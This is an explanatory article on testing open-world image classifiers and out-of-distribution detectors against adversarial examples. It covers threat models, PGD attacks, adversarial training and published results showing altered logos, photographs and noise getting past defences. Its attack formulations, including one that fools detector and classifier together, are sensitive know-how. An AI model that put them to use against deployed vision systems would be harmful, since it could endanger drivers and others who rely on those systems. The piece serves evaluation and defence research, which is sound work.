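# Testing open-world learning systems against all possible adversarial examples

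## What an open-world system is and what a robustness claim covers

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Developers usually build one with machine learning, adjusting a model until it labels many known examples correctly and then measuring its accuracy on further examples from the same source. That accuracy is little guide to how the classifier will handle inputs from other sources, and a camera or an upload form can supply inputs of any kind. An open-world learning system therefore adds a way to reject inputs that the classifier was not trained to handle. People can also design inputs, called adversarial examples, to make the system fail. It is hard to test whether a system withstands all of them, partly because "all" has several meanings.

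### A sign classifier on a street with shop logos

In *DARTS*, a study of attacks on the vision systems of self-driving cars, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on small photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign. The network correctly classified 98.5% of other photographs from the same collection. The training distribution is the hypothetical population that both sets of photographs come from, and a new photograph from that population is an in-distribution input.

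On the road, a separate program picks circular shapes out of the video frame and passes each one to the network. Many round things beside a road are not traffic signs, but the network still returns 43 numbers for any image. The largest number determines the label and serves as the confidence score. A shop logo is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input because none of the 43 labels fits it. Sitawarin and colleagues handled logos by having the software discard any detection whose confidence falls below a threshold, which is a form of abstention.

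This worked with ordinary logos. In an example from a companion paper, *Rogue Signs* (2018), the network labelled a plain logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, and the software rejected it. Under 100 random changes of angle, brightness and size, the network gave the logos shifting labels with low average confidence, while it labelled real signs correctly with a confidence close to 1. Blank coloured discs were an exception. The network labelled them with high confidence, though the label changed with the light and the angle. *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes a car that slowed and stopped for an unaltered logo. The story deserves some caution, because The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) traced it to Burger King's own advertising campaign.

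A confidence threshold is the simplest OOD detector. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) describes detectors in general as programs that compute a distance between an input and the familiar data, then reject inputs beyond a cut-off. The distance may be the classifier's uncertainty, the gap between the input and the training data in the network's internal representation, or the error a second network makes when reconstructing the image. Researchers commonly set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The detector then rejects one real sign in twenty, and a looser cut-off would reject fewer signs but let more logos through.

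Some papers also call an input "out-of-distribution" when it belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies the term to street signs photographed in the late afternoon when the training pictures were taken at noon. *Generalist++* (2025) applies it to variants of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with the classes unchanged. In both cases the classifier should still give the old labels. Under the stricter definition in *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019), which fits the logo, the input comes from a different distribution and its classes do not overlap with the classifier's.

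### How an attacker alters an input

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Most experiments use a narrower definition, in which the attacker takes an existing input as the starting point and may change it only within a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). For images, the budget usually limits the change to each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a pixel that starts at 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108, and the changed image looks much the same to a person as the original.

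The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has full access to the system, including the network's internal parameters and any defence. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend testing against the white-box attacker because, as cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century, security should not depend on keeping the design secret. An attacker who starts without white-box access may also be able to approximate it. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that an attacker could buy or rent a car of the right model, query its classifier and train a close copy.

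The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first picks a score to raise, such as the network's error on the true label. The gradient of that score shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the score. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in the helpful direction, pulls back any pixel that has left the budget, and repeats, often a hundred times or more. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one step is

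$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

where L is the error, α the size of the step, S the set of allowed changes, and Π the operation that pulls the image back inside the budget around the starting point x. In a targeted attack the attacker instead lowers the error with respect to a chosen wrong label, such as "Stop".

For the logos, Sitawarin and colleagues used a method similar to PGD, but it penalised large changes instead of forbidding them. They averaged over random angles, brightnesses and sizes so that a printed copy would still work. The network then read one altered logo as "Stop" with a confidence of 1.0, and the software accepted it. The threshold could not prevent this because it rejects only low-confidence inputs, and the attack raises confidence.

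Adversarial training is the best-known defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner layer finds the most damaging allowed change δ to an example x with true label y, and the outer layer adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the damage. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and trains the network on the results. If the remaining error were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network. But PGD only approximates the worst change, so a good score is evidence for that guarantee, not proof of it. On CIFAR-10, the trained network kept a modest 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks tried. The guarantee is also limited to altered versions of examples from D, the training distribution. In the street example, it covers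 altered traffic signs but not logos.

### The correct answer for an input without a label

A stop sign with a few altered pixels is still a stop sign, but none of the network's 43 labels is correct for an altered logo, so we can't call its output a mistake until we decide what the system should do. Sehwag and colleagues require a robust open-world system to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and to classify in-distribution inputs correctly, in both cases whether or not an attacker has altered them. By this standard, the only correct response to a logo is to reject it.

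Their main measure is narrower than their standard. They report the target success rate, the share of attacked inputs that are assigned the class the attacker chose, partly because an untargeted attack is hard to define when an input has no true label to move away from. This measure can make a defence look stronger than it is. If the attacker wants "Stop" and the network classifies the input as "No passing" with full confidence, the attack counts as a failure even though the car still obeys a sign that does not exist.

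Researchers disagree about whether a model may abstain on familiar inputs that an attacker has altered. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which a model must answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and can abstain on any adversarial picture without penalty. They required at least 80% accuracy on a private set of clean pictures so that a model couldn't win by abstaining on everything. Sehwag and colleagues would count abstention on an altered bicycle as an error. Their stricter rule seems right for a self-driving car, which may drive straight through a junction if its software discards a defaced stop sign.

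### Three blanks

A robustness claim can be defined by three things: the starting inputs, the changes made to them, and the kind of attacker. The claim is that this attacker cannot obtain an incorrect output, or can do so only in a stated share of cases. Carlini and colleagues use a similar specification, called a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

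Published claims tend to omit the starting points. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, gives as a model of a complete claim 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access who may change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same budget as 8 out of 255. This covers the changes and the attacker but not the starting points, which readers assume by convention to be the test set. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether the attacker chooses the starting point or receives one at random from the data. Somebody attacking a sign classifier, for example, can choose any billboard in town.

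Carlini and colleagues stress that an attack outside the scope of a robustness claim does not refute the claim, though they add that such attacks are useful research. If a developer claims that a system is robust to altered traffic signs and an attacker fools it with a logo, the claim still holds, but it is too narrow for a system used on the street.

### Four readings of "all possible adversarial examples"

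Filling the blanks in different ways gives four readings of the phrase.

| Reading | Starting points | Changes | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every small change to test data | Unused examples from the training distribution | Within the budget | Full knowledge, but able to alter only the input |
| Every small change to any input | Anything the system can receive, including logos and random noise | Within the budget | The same |
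| Any input at all | None needed | Any | The same |
| Any attacker strategy | None needed | Any, including changes to the sensors or the model | Anyone, by any route |

Mądry and colleagues train models against small changes to test data, and Carlini and colleagues found that most defences up to 2019 were also limited to such changes.

Extending the claim to small changes to any input makes it cover every possible image, just as "any input at all" does, because any image can be a starting point. The two claims differ in how the correct output is decided. A starting point makes this easy, because a slightly altered logo is still a logo and the system should still reject it. But no useful system can satisfy the claim if it is taken literally. A long series of tiny changes, each within the allowed size, can turn a stop sign into a logo, and a system that handles both correctly must switch its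 answer somewhere along the way. A workable version must either exempt the ambiguous images in between or restrict the starting points to clear cases.

When an attack has no starting image, someone has to decide what the submitted image shows. Brown and colleagues used human judges. The attacker may submit any image, made by any method, with full access to the defence's code and parameters, and a single confident mistake breaks the defence. But an image counts only if all the judges agree that it plainly shows a bird or plainly shows a bicycle, which excludes ambiguous images and images of anything else. A model in this contest could therefore label a shop logo "bird" with complete confidence and without penalty. So even a rule that lets attackers submit any image can leave out the inputs that define an open-world system, and a robustness claim for such a system must also cover rejecting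 inputs outside its known classes.

Real attackers can often make more than small changes to an input, but they still face some constraints. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture heavily because viewers will accept this as long as they can follow the fight. Malware can take any form as long as it still works. The sign attacker needs an object that arouses no suspicion at the roadside, which can still allow large changes. Sitawarin and colleagues coloured in the words "Hello, World" on a blank disc, with no penalty on the size of the change, and the network classified the result as "Stop" with a confidence of 1.0.

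A claim of robustness to any attacker strategy would have to cover more than the classifier's outputs. Carlini and colleagues note that an unconstrained attacker could flip bits in the network's stored parameters, corrupt the data pipeline or plant a backdoor, and they exclude all of these because no defence against adversarial examples could survive them. In a subtler case, described in *DARTS*, Sitawarin and colleagues printed signs behind an array of tiny lenses, so that a driver and a camera looking from different angles saw different pictures. The car is deceived even though the camera receives an image of a genuine traffic sign and the network labels it correctly.

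An attacker's options also depend on who moves first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that if the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples made with that method and train on them. A developer who releases a fixed model moves first, so the attacker can tailor the method to that model.

### From unknown objects to unknown attacks

The open-world problem did not originally involve attackers. *Revisiting Open World Object Detection* (2022) credits Walter Scheirer and colleagues with the first formal definition of open-set recognition, in which objects of unknown classes can appear after training. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) added that a system should label a novel object "unknown", pass it to people for a proper label, and then learn the new class without retraining from scratch. *What Can We Learn from Harry Potter?* (2025), a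 study of unusual videos as training data, still describes open-world learning as both recognising novelty and adapting to it. Security research has mostly kept the requirement to reject unknown inputs without requiring the system to learn from them. Song and colleagues, for example, treat an open-world system as a classifier with an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

Bendale and Boult measured the danger from unknown objects by adapting open space risk, a measure from earlier work by Scheirer and colleagues. When a recogniser assigns a region of the input space to a class, open space risk is the share of that region that lies far from every training example. Bendale and Boult proved that if scores fall suitably with distance from the training data, some threshold brings this share arbitrarily close to zero, though they warned that a system with zero risk may recognise little beyond its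 training examples. Because the measure is a ratio of volumes, it suits settings where nobody chooses unfamiliar objects to fool the system, but an attacker who can search needs only one point in whatever space remains.

In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues observed that research on open-world learning had left out adversaries, while research on adversarial examples had kept to attacks that start from in-distribution inputs. When they started attacks from OOD inputs instead, several defences did markedly worse than their published tests had suggested. They closed by calling for "rigorous evaluation methods" to determine an open-world system's robustness "against all possible adversarial examples", but did not say which reading of that phrase they meant. Their own experiments mostly tested small changes to inputs from a handful of OOD datasets. These are a sample of the cases in the table's second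 row, but the phrase covers at least the third row as well. A few months earlier, Carlini and colleagues had explained why such robustness is hard to establish. They called it a "negative goal", because a defence achieves it only if no attack can get past it, and a list of failed attacks, however long, does not show that.

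## Experiments that start attacks from unfamiliar inputs

Sehwag and colleagues kept the network, the attack and the budget the same, and measured how much an attacker gains by starting from different images. They call an adversarial example built from an out-of-distribution (OOD) image an OOD adversarial example.

### How the comparison worked

The team used 11 neural networks, each trained on one of three image collections: MNIST, which holds small handwritten digits; CIFAR-10; and ImageNet, which holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used six of the networks in the classifier experiments and the other five to test detectors. The OOD images for each network came from the two collections it was not trained on and from three other sources: VOC12, a standard set of photographs of everyday objects; 10,000 pictures from a website that serves random photographs; and 10,000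 images of Gaussian noise, whose pixel values vary randomly around mid-grey.

The attacker had full access to the network and ran PGD for 100 to 1,000 steps. For each image, the team drew a target at random from all the classes except the one the network already predicted. The target success rate at a budget of zero is 0% from every source, because no image starts out classified as its target.

Sehwag and colleagues give two reasons for limiting the changes to an image that is already unfamiliar. An attacker may need to preserve the image's content, as with a logo that must still look like a logo. Using a limit also shows how close adversarial examples lie to arbitrary points in the input space. Only the second reason applies to noise, which has no content to preserve. An attacker who can submit noise can therefore ignore the limit, and would then succeed more often than the measured rates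 suggest.

The starting point hardly mattered on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The target success rate reached about 100% by a budget of 8, whether attacks started from familiar or unfamiliar images. The team then attacked a network of the same design that had been adversarially trained, also at a budget of 8.

| Starting images | Random target, budget 8 | Least likely target, budget 8 | Least likely target, budget 16 |
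|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 22.9% | 5.1% | 48.6% |
| MNIST | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 4.9% | 53.9% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 12.2% | 63.7% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 11.3% | 74.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 7.1% | 100% |

With random targets, attacks that started from any source except MNIST succeeded at least about twice as often as those that started from familiar inputs, and attacks from noise succeeded almost four times as often. When Sehwag and colleagues had PGD optimise a different score, the six sources kept the same order, with success rates from 5.7% for MNIST to 87.3% for noise. They speculated that MNIST's low rate was due to the particular structure of its images.

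The comparison used only one trained network for each defence and collection. Retraining from a different random start might shift any of these figures by a few points, but probably not enough to close a gap of 22 points or more. Later that year, Sehwag, Sitawarin and colleagues (2019) again concluded, in the workshop paper *Analyzing the robustness of open-world machine learning*, that OOD adversarial examples are a strong threat to adversarial training.

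### Three claims about the same network

A developer who tested this network in the usual way would report an attack success rate of 22.9%. This figure applies to an attacker who must use a random CIFAR-10-style photograph and a random target.

The average over the five OOD sources is 47.8%, but it depends heavily on which collections the team included. Without MNIST the average would be 58.5%, and without noise it would be 37.8%. The five sources are not a fair sample of any population of unfamiliar images, so the average describes only an attacker who picks among these five with equal probability.

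The figure for noise, 87.9%, describes an attacker who has tried all five sources and kept the best. This is the closest figure to what a security engineer would want to know, but it is only a lower bound on what an attacker can do, because a sixth source might work better. Noise is also not always the best choice. Sehwag and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network defended by adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training that encourages the network to give similar outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image. Attacks reached their target at least 98.8% of the time from familiar images and from each of the four sources of OOD pictures, but only 48.5% of the time from noise. Testing only noise would therefore have made the defence look stronger than testing any of the other sources.

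All three figures are shares of starting images for which the attack worked, but an attacker with full access needs only one success. They can run the attack in private on as many images as they like and submit one that works. Even MNIST, the weakest source, would supply about 51 working images per thousand, so for this attacker the difference between 5.1% and 87.9% is mostly computing time. The rates matter more for someone who cannot choose the starting image, such as a vandal who wants to alter a particular billboard.

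### Why adversarial training leaves a gap

The adversarial training objective has no term for OOD images, so the network's response to a picture of a mushroom or to random noise is a by-product of what it learned from in-distribution images.

The largest gap in the study fits this account. Against an MNIST network adversarially trained to withstand changes of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker reached a random target from only 1.5% of digits, but from 95.4% to 100% of inputs from each of the five OOD sources. Digits may be easy to protect in a way that does not carry over to other images, though the team did not test this. Nearly every pixel in MNIST is black (0) or white (1). After a change of 0.3, a black pixel is still below one half and a white one still above it, so a network that in effect rounded each pixel would recover the original digit. Photographs contain many grey pixels,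 and the same change can leave a pixel that starts at 0.4 on either side of one half.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that added the missing term. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, trained networks on attacked familiar images and attacked unfamiliar ones together. In the notation used earlier for adversarial training, their objective is

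$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S'} L(\theta, x+\delta, u)\right]$$

The left half is ordinary adversarial training. The right half, weighted by λ, trains the network to give every class equal confidence on an unfamiliar picture, even after an attacker has altered it. D_out is a large collection of unrelated pictures, S′ is the set of changes allowed to them, and u is the equal-confidence output.

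To compare the two kinds of training, Augustin and colleagues let an attacker raise the network's confidence on OOD images from collections not used in training. They then calculated how often a random familiar image still received more confidence than a random attacked one, where 50% is chance. An undefended CIFAR-10 network scored 1.6%, so it was almost always more confident on the attacked OOD image. Adversarial training on familiar images alone raised the score to 57.4%. Adding the second half of the objective raised it to 83.6%, while accuracy on attacked familiar images went from 70.4% to 73.3%. Much of the gap can therefore be removed by training that also covers OOD images, at least for OOD images that resemble those in the added collection.

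The step from 1.6% to 57.4% shows that adversarial training helps somewhat even in cases the training did not cover. Sehwag found a similar effect, with the rate from ImageNet pictures falling from about 100% to 44.9%. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, arguing that adversarial training also secures the network's confidence estimates against common attacks, with no special defence needed. They reason that a network trained this way starts out less confident, so an attacker has to raise its confidence further. They prove that the network is less confident for a problem with two classes and unlimited training data.

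However, the proof covers only examples in the training data, which is the restriction in dispute. Ledda and colleagues also ran experiments on 23 robust networks from a public collection. Their OOD starting points were 800 MNIST digits, and they added 800 pictures from ten CIFAR-100 classes that closely resemble the CIFAR-10 classes. Sehwag's attacker had the least success starting from MNIST, and the tests included no noise. A developer could therefore accept their whole argument and still have a network on which attacks succeed from 87.9% of noise images.

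### A proof that did not cover the starting points

Sehwag and colleagues ran the same comparison on a provable defence developed by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. The method computes an upper limit on the harm that any change to an image within the budget can do, and training lowers that limit for the training images. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the attacker made the classifier assign a randomly chosen target class to 0.6% of digits, 72.1% of ImageNet pictures and 79.0% of noise images.

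These attacks did not violate the proof, but they show that robustness proven on MNIST need not hold on other inputs. The proof guarantees only that, for this network, changes within a budget of 0.1 can cause errors on at most a certain share of MNIST test digits. It does not cover attacks that start from photographs. One could also run the same computation on a single photograph, but for every photograph that was successfully attacked, a correct computation would give no guarantee, because the label changed within the budget.

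Even a certificate for the photograph would be of limited use. If the network classifies a picture of a mushroom as a 4, for example, the certificate would establish that no small change to the picture alters that classification, which is already wrong for an open-world system.

Against the provably trained CIFAR-10 network, the attacker succeeded 15.1% of the time from familiar images, between 3.9% and 26.4% from the four sources of OOD pictures, and 29.1% from noise. These results do not test the network's guarantee, because the developers had trained it for a budget of 2 and Sehwag and colleagues attacked it at 8. Even attacks that started from CIFAR-10 pictures therefore fell outside the proof. They accepted this mismatch because training at 8 left a network that classified only 27.1% of clean pictures correctly. The comparison between sources is still fair, because the same mismatch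 applied to all of them. The network they attacked was also weak, with 66.2% accuracy on clean pictures.

### Classes that the attacker cannot reach

A random target is often an easy one, so Sehwag and colleagues repeated each attack with the hardest target, the class to which the network had assigned the lowest confidence. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at budget 8, success rates fell to between 0% and 12.2%, and the gap between unfamiliar and familiar inputs largely closed. Attacks starting from ImageNet pictures succeeded no more often than those starting from familiar ones, and the rate for noise fell from 87.9% to 7.1%.

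A likely reason is that the network has lower confidence on unfamiliar images. Its average confidence was 0.93 on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, about 0.74 on the OOD photographs and 0.52 on noise. When several classes have nearly equal scores, a small change can give any of them the highest score, but not a class that scored far below them. If this is right, the high rates for random targets show that an attacker can usually get an unfamiliar image assigned to some other class, and often to a particular one, but not to any class they choose.

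This limit depends on the budget and the network. At budget 16, twice the network's training budget, success rates for the least likely class rose to between 48.6% and 100% from every source except MNIST. The adversarially trained MNIST network lacked this protection even at its own training budget, and attacks reached the least likely digit for 92% to 100% of OOD images. A developer whose system has one especially dangerous class, such as "Stop" on a motorway, should therefore test that class separately instead of relying on an average over random targets.

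### Errors on inputs that have no right answer

All of these networks had to assign every image to one of their classes. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks*, trace adversarial examples partly to this design. They argue that a model built to classify every point in the input space will make confident decisions where it had no training data. On this view, a classifier without a reject option has already failed on an ImageNet picture before any attack. Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, draw the same conclusion and run only targeted attacks, because by their definition any OOD image already counts as a successful untargeted attack.

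The target success rate therefore measures how far an attacker can control the error. When attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network started from photographs, the attacker gained mostly this control and little confidence. The network's average confidence was 0.74 on unaltered ImageNet pictures and 0.78 in the successful attacks. Attacks from noise raised confidence more, from 0.52 to 0.86. Both results were below the network's 0.93 confidence on real CIFAR-10 pictures, so a confidence threshold might still catch some of these images. However, the attacker did not have to beat a threshold in this experiment.

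It is also unclear whether every successful attack produces an error. Augustin and colleagues found that when an attacker changes an image enough to fool a robust network, recognisable features of the target class often appear, such as pointed ears for a cat or antlers for a deer. A network that gives such an image the target label is not clearly wrong. The features emerged at a total change of about 1.0, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. A limit of 8 out of 255 on every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image allows a total change of up to 1.7, so some of Sehwag's successful images may have contained faint features of the target class. This concern is weaker for OOD images than for familiar ones, because Augustin and colleagues also found that ordinary adversarial training leaves a network too confident about altered OOD images before any strong features are visible.

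### Later attacks without a pixel budget

Researchers have since produced many confident misclassifications from unfamiliar inputs, but mostly without limiting how much the image could change. Their results are therefore more informative about arbitrary inputs than about small changes, and are hard to compare with the 2019 figures.

The idea is older than Sehwag's study. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved abstract patterns and static that people could not recognise as anything but that leading networks of the time labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated those experiments on newer networks and then tried a much simpler attack that starts from a black image. It picks a random pixel and colour channel, tries a random value, and keeps the change if the network's confidence in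 the target class goes up. It stops after 50,000 tries. The attacker needs to see the confidence scores but nothing inside the network.

Against ViT-B/16, a transformer network published in 2020, this procedure succeeded for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a median confidence in the target of 99.6% and fewer than 4% of the pixels changed from black. Against ResNet-50, an older design, it succeeded for 96% of the classes, so the newer network's better accuracy on photographs did not make it harder to fool with nearly black images. In Sehwag's experiment at budget 8, by contrast, the least likely classes were out of reach, but that network had gone through adversarial training and none of Gupta's had.

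Gupta and colleagues also retrained each network with such images as an extra class, and the attack still succeeded for every class on ViT-B/16. This is limited evidence against the remedy, because they retrained only the last layer and gave the attacker three times as many tries.

An image of scattered dots would look suspicious to a person. Hu and Pang avoid this by searching among the outputs of an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. They trained one generator on photographs of faces and another on cartoon faces. The attacker adjusts the numbers until the classifier assigns the resulting face to the target class, such as "airplane". The pixels may change freely, but the picture still looks like the generator's usual output. When the attacker had full access to undefended CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign classifiers, the attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of trials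 on average. Hu and Pang used only ten images per class, so their figures for single classes are rough.

They also ran conventional attacks at budget 8 from real faces and cartoons, which nearly replicates Sehwag's test on undefended networks. PGD reached the chosen class in 100% of trials on CIFAR-10, and in 99.3% (faces) and 95.6% (cartoons) on traffic signs. When the attacker could see only the classifier's outputs, four standard attacks had success rates between 2% and 27% on traffic signs, while the search through the generator reached about 90%. A developer who relied on the standard attacks would have seriously underestimated what an outsider with a face generator could do. The study does not test Sehwag's main finding, because it includes no network adversarially trained on familiar images alone.

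Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, did include an adversarially trained network, in an attack that runs in the opposite direction. The attacker begins with a familiar image and must change it by at least a set amount, while keeping the network's original label. In symbols, the attacker looks for an image x′ such that

$$D(x, x') > \epsilon_l \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y$$

where D is the distance from the original x, ε_l the smallest change allowed, and y the original label. The attack thus arrives at an unfamiliar image instead of starting from one. On CIFAR-10, pictures dissolved into coloured static while ordinary networks kept the label at a confidence of about 1.0. An adversarially trained network with 45% accuracy under conventional attack was no harder to fool in this way.

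That result supports the view that adversarial training does little for inputs far from the training images, but it does not reproduce the comparison of starting points. Some trace of the original object also evidently survived in the static, because a second, independently trained network still recognised 48.5% of the altered pictures, against about 15% when Borji added the same amount of random noise. The first network may therefore have been right to keep its label in some cases. Borji tested human vision directly only in a pilot with five people.

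Attacks on models that connect images with text need not target a single class. CLIP, a widely used family of such models, scores how well an image matches any caption. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes artificial images that each score highly against many unrelated captions. The paper's explanation is that CLIP gives even a well-matched image and caption a fairly low similarity score, so an image unlike any natural picture can score higher on a whole range of captions. Cropping such an image or covering part of it can spoil the attack, because the misleading information is spread over the entire image.

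## Experiments that attack the detector and the classifier together

The 2019 comparison of starting points used classifiers that had to label every image. An open-world system also has a detector, so an attacker who wants a car to read a logo as "Stop" must find a single change that both gets the logo past the detector and makes the classifier label it "Stop". On ordinary networks the detector has turned out to be a weak obstacle, and the defences researchers have since built to strengthen it only partly withstand attack.

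### How a detector scores an input

A confidence detector starts from the raw number f_i(x) that the network computes for each class i. A standard function, the softmax, turns these numbers into confidences that add up to 1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, write the score behind ODIN, a well-known detector of this kind, as

$$S(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

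When the temperature T is 1, this is the ordinary confidence. ODIN typically sets T to 1,000, which evens out the confidences so they no longer bunch up near 1. Before scoring an image, it also shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the score. It then rejects images with low scores.

A feature-distance detector looks inside the network, where each image becomes a list of numbers z, its features. The Mahalanobis detector records the average features μ_c of each class and the way features vary around those averages (the covariance matrix Σ). It scores a new image by its distance from the nearest class:

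$$D(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which familiar images vary a lot, so an ordinary difference between two cats has little effect. Deep-SVDD, a related method, trains a separate network, encloses the familiar features in a single sphere and rejects any image whose features fall outside it.

A reconstruction detector also works without the classifier, using an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress familiar images and rebuild them. The autoencoder tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the detector scores each image by the size of the reconstruction error.

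Developers usually set the threshold using only the scores of familiar images, so that 95% of those images pass. The miss rate, which is the share of OOD images that also pass, therefore depends on where the OOD images come from and has to be measured separately.

### Why raising confidence also defeats the detector

As the altered shop logo showed, an attack that raises the network's confidence in "Stop" also pushes the image above the detector's confidence threshold, even if the attacker ignores the detector. Sehwag and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 networks, using ordinary PGD with random targets and no adjustment for the detector.

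They first tested ODIN on a DenseNet, a common network design. Without an attack, it caught more than 78% of the images from every OOD source. When the photographs and digits were attacked with a budget of 8, it missed between 68.8% (ImageNet) and 81.6% (internet photographs) of them, depending on the source. At a budget of 16, it missed at least 97.4%. It missed none of the attacked noise images at 8 and 4.2% at 16, but with a Wide ResNet, a different design, it missed almost all of them.

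The other detector was a confidence-calibrated classifier. During training, a generator makes synthetic images at the edge of the familiar data, and the classifier learns to spread its confidence for these images evenly over the classes. At a budget of 8, it missed 42.5% to 47.1% of the attacked photographs, 20.9% of the noise images and 4.6% of the digits. Doubling the budget hardly changed these figures, and even an attack with no limit left the miss rate well below 100%.

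That plateau is suspicious because an attacker with no limit could replace the picture with a real CIFAR-10 photograph, and the detector accepts 95% of those by design. PGD must have failed to find changes that exist, probably because the network's gradients provided little useful information, as Sehwag and colleagues speculate. The 47% is therefore a lower bound on what a better attack could achieve.

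### An attack with a term for each component

Feature-distance and reconstruction detectors do not reward confidence, so the attacker has to deal with them explicitly. Song and colleagues did this by adding the detector to the attack's objective:

$$\min_{x \in H}\; \lambda\, D_h(x) + \ell(f(x), y^{*})$$

Here H is the set of images within the budget of the starting image, D_h is the distance that the detector computes, and ℓ is the classification loss for the target class y*, which is small when the classifier is confident in that class. The weight λ sets how much the detector's distance counts relative to the classification loss. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary targeted attack, while a very large λ produces images that pass the detector but may get any label. Song and colleagues ran PGD for 100 to 1,000 steps at a budget of 8, tried several values of λ and kept the best results. They counted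 an attack as successful only if the image passed the detector and the classifier assigned it the target class, and they call the share of successful attacks the open-world target success rate.

They tested six detectors on CIFAR-10: the four above, outlier exposure and network agnostophobia. The last two train the classifier to give low confidence on a collection of unrelated images, then use its confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs. Each cell below gives the miss rate in per cent, first on unaltered images and then under attack.

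| Detector | MNIST | VOC12 | ImageNet | Internet photographs | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 28.2 → 100 | 17.8 → 100 | 24.7 → 100 | 30.3 → 100 | 13.3 → 99.6 | 12.1 → 73.1 |
| Network agnostophobia | 15.6 → 99.5 | 25.3 → 96.3 | 22.2 → 97.1 | 14.0 → 99.4 | 0 → 45.8 | 0 → 35.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 8.9 → 94.1 | 10.8 → 95.4 | 7.3 → 88.7 | 76.5 → 97.3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
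| Autoencoder | 0 → 0 | 56.1 → 88.2 | 53.5 → 82.5 | 93.6 → 99.2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Deep-SVDD | 59.8 → 100 | 51.6 → 99.9 | 58.6 → 99.5 | 97.9 → 100 | 18.4 → 99.0 | 0 → 59.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 18.5 → 99.2 | 23.4 → 99.5 | 31.1 → 100 | 24.6 → 99.8 | 0 → 71.2 | 0 → 21.8 |

An ordinary classifier assigned almost every image that got past a detector to its target class, so it adds almost no protection once the detector fails. The open-world target success rate is within two percentage points of the attacked miss rate in every case except ODIN on uniform noise, where the target success rate is 58.4%.

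Noise is the attacker's worst starting point when the attack must fool both the detector and the classifier, although it was the best against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier alone. The Mahalanobis and autoencoder detectors rejected every noise image, with or without an attack.

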